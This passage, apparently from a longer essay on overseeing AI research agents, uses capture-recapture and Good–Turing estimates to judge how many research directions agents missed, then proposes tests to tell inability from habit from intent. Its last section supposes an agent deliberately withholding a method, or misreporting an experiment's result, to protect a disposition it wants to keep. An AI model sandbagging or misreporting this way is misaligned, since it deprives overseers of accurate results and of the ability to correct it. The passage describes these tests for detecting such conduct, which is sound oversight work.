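Together the two searches found 30 + 24 − 18 = 36 directions. Their overlap suggests a total of about 30 × 24 / 18 = 40, so about four remain to be found. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake the same way. They mark the fish in one catch, return them to the water and see what share of the next catch has marks.

With numbers this small, sampling error alone means the true total could be anywhere from 36 to about 45. The estimate also depends on a judgment about whether two differently worded proposals describe the same direction. If a stricter judge matched only 12 pairs, the estimated total would rise to 60, with 18 directions still unseen.

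The company can also use a single pile of proposals to estimate the chance that the next proposal will name a new direction. If 30 out of 200 proposals each name a direction that appears nowhere else in the pile, that chance is about 30/200, or 15%. This is called the Good–Turing estimate.

Of the 200 proposals, 30 have a direction that appears in none of the other 199, so each of those 30 would have been new if it had arrived last. The next proposal is in much the same position, so its chance of being new is about 15%. This figure doesn't show how many directions remain, since it could come from 50 that each have a 0.3% chance of turning up next or from 500 that each have a 0.03% chance. It also doesn't show whether any of them is worth trying.

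#### Why shared training makes both estimates too low

If two agents share the blind spots of similar training, their lists overlap heavily, and the company concludes that little is left.

Suppose there are 80 directions, 30 familiar and 50 unusual. Each agent has an 80% chance of finding each familiar one but only an 8% chance of finding each unusual one. On average, each agent will find 28 directions, and two agents will have about 19.5 in common. The formula then gives a total of about 40, which is half the true number.

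The proposals in the pile have the same problem. If copies of one model wrote all 200, the 15% is the chance that another copy will add something new. A person from a different field might do so half the time. Similarly, late in a run, nearly every method used by the agents that Chen and colleagues studied came from one family. An estimate from those methods alone would put the chance of seeing another family close to zero, even though the same agents had used several families a day or so earlier.

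Mixing models recovered little more than a third of the missing breadth in Tang and Yang's data, since ideas from different models were on average 0.570 apart. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite a study in which nine AI judges from seven model families were equivalent to only about two independent votes, after accounting for their shared errors. That study concerned judging, but shared training could also affect the ideas models propose. Alizadeh and colleagues cite evidence that people who brainstorm with a language model come up with less varied ideas, so human searchers who use one may not be independent either.

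People and agents can reach similar ideas even when they work separately. In Chen and colleagues' study, the best human idea and the best agent method on deception shared the same core approach of training the model to give the same honest answer under pressure as without it. Both also drew on two of the same earlier papers.

The company can check its estimate with a third search, done by an outsider. If the first two searches found 36 of an estimated 40 directions, then about 18 of 20 directions the outsider proposes should already be on the combined list. If only 10 of the 20 are, the estimate was far too low, and the outsider's search suggests a total nearer 72. The outsider's training and reading should differ as much as possible from the first two searchers', but the company shouldn't tell the outsider to avoid the usual ideas, because that would artificially reduce the overlap and make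 the estimate too high.

None of this helps with a direction that no searcher would raise. Suppose there are 40 familiar directions, and one searcher has a 75% chance of finding each while the other has a 60% chance. They will find 30 and 24 on average, with 18 in common, as in the first example. If there are also 60 directions that neither could think of, the counts don't change, so the formula still gives 40 when the true number is 100.

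### What a gap proves

Suppose an outsider names the thirteenth method, and it lowers the deception rate to 3%. The company then knows that its agent's search was incomplete, but not why. The agent may have been unable to find the method, missed it out of habit, or left it out on purpose. It may also have searched sensibly and been unlucky.

Even complete logs may not settle this. Kirgis and colleagues had complete logs and still disagreed about whether their agents lacked creativity, lacked judgement or had become stuck on their first interpretation of the problem. To find out, the company needs to change something about the task and see whether the gap closes.

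#### A hint

The company can start with a hint that doesn't give the answer away, such as "what do all 12 methods have in common?" If the agent then proposes the thirteenth, it already had the knowledge, so habit explains why it missed the method better than inability does. If the agent needs a strong hint, or has to be told the whole method, it probably couldn't have found the method alone.

According to *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026), the prompts in Station, a research environment for AI agents, ask for up to three technical assumptions that everyone relies on without question, and for advice on how an agent can depart from them. Gusev and Bernal Neira report that Station's agents produced five new constructions on 12 selected mathematical tasks, though no independent mathematician had reviewed them. Without a comparison with runs that lacked the prompts, this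 doesn't show that the prompts led to the constructions.

In Chen and colleagues' novelty test, agents working on two problems could train a method only if an AI judge found it sufficiently surprising. On a scale of 1 to 100, the novelty of the winning methods rose from 39 to 64 on one problem and from 42 to 66 on the other. The human ideas scored 36 and 41. Claude models gave all these ratings, so a human expert might rank the methods differently. Still, the agents could produce less conventional methods when they had to, which suggests that habit explains part of their usual narrowness.

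The two unusual methods matched or beat the ordinary ones on the benchmarks, but in simulated conversations one was much safer and the other was worse. Forcing an agent away from its usual ideas can show that it is able to explore others without showing that they were worth exploring.

A general instruction to explore is a weaker hint, and the agents in the shadow evaluations ignored such an instruction. This doesn't prove that they had no better ideas, because they didn't follow the instruction long enough to find out.

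#### A different model or a larger budget

If another model proposes the thirteenth method right away, the gap is at least partly due to the first model or the software around it. Kirgis and colleagues reran one of their questions with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own software. That agent also made no original contribution and ran tests that were too small. This makes it less likely that a peculiarity of Claude Opus 4.8 or its software is the whole explanation, but two models with similar training could just as easily share a habit as a lack of ability.

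The rerun also shows why the company should look at how an agent spends its budget. The GPT-5.6 Sol agent spent the $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying different hypotheses, and had little left to test the best one properly. More money might have helped it, but probably not the Opus 4.8 agents, which left more than half of their budget unspent. When Kirgis and colleagues gave them another 24 hours, one tried a new method, which failed, and neither produced an acceptable paper.

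More time didn't always help Chen and colleagues' agents either. In a week-long run with 12 agents and a much larger model, the winning method appeared 80 hours before the end, and none of the 112 later submissions beat it. If an agent given extra time produces only more variants of the same method, a lack of time didn't keep it from trying others. But if it reaches the thirteenth method on the second day, it may have been working through its options in a sensible order.

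#### Questions with a known answer

An agent could miss one method by chance, so the company should repeat these tests on old questions where it already knows a fruitful direction. For example, the agent might name that direction unaided on eight of 20 questions, and on 17 after a mild hint. Habit would then probably explain about nine of the 12 initial misses, and lack of knowledge the other three. The company could reduce the misses from habit by changing the agent's instructions, but it would need a better model or another searcher to address those from lack of knowledge.

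A shadow evaluation is an expensive version of this test, in which the known direction isn't yet public. In either version, the company shouldn't fail an agent for proposing a different direction that works, because the company's own researchers may have missed it.

Intent is the hardest explanation to test, because an agent that wants to hide a method could also ignore hints. The company could give the agent the method and ask it to run the experiment, then have someone else run it too. If the agent reports 12% and the second run gives 3%, incompetence could still explain the difference, but ignorance of the method couldn't.

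A better test varies what the agent stands to gain. The company could prepare 40 questions where the best direction would weaken a disposition that the agent may want to keep, and 40 equally difficult questions where it would not. If the agent missed the best direction on 24 of the first 40 and 12 of the second, chance would produce a difference that large less than 1% of the time. If the two sets were equally difficult, neither ignorance nor a general habit would explain the difference well. Equal difficulty is hard to prove, though, because the questions that bear on an agent's own dispositions may also be the ones on which researchers have published least.
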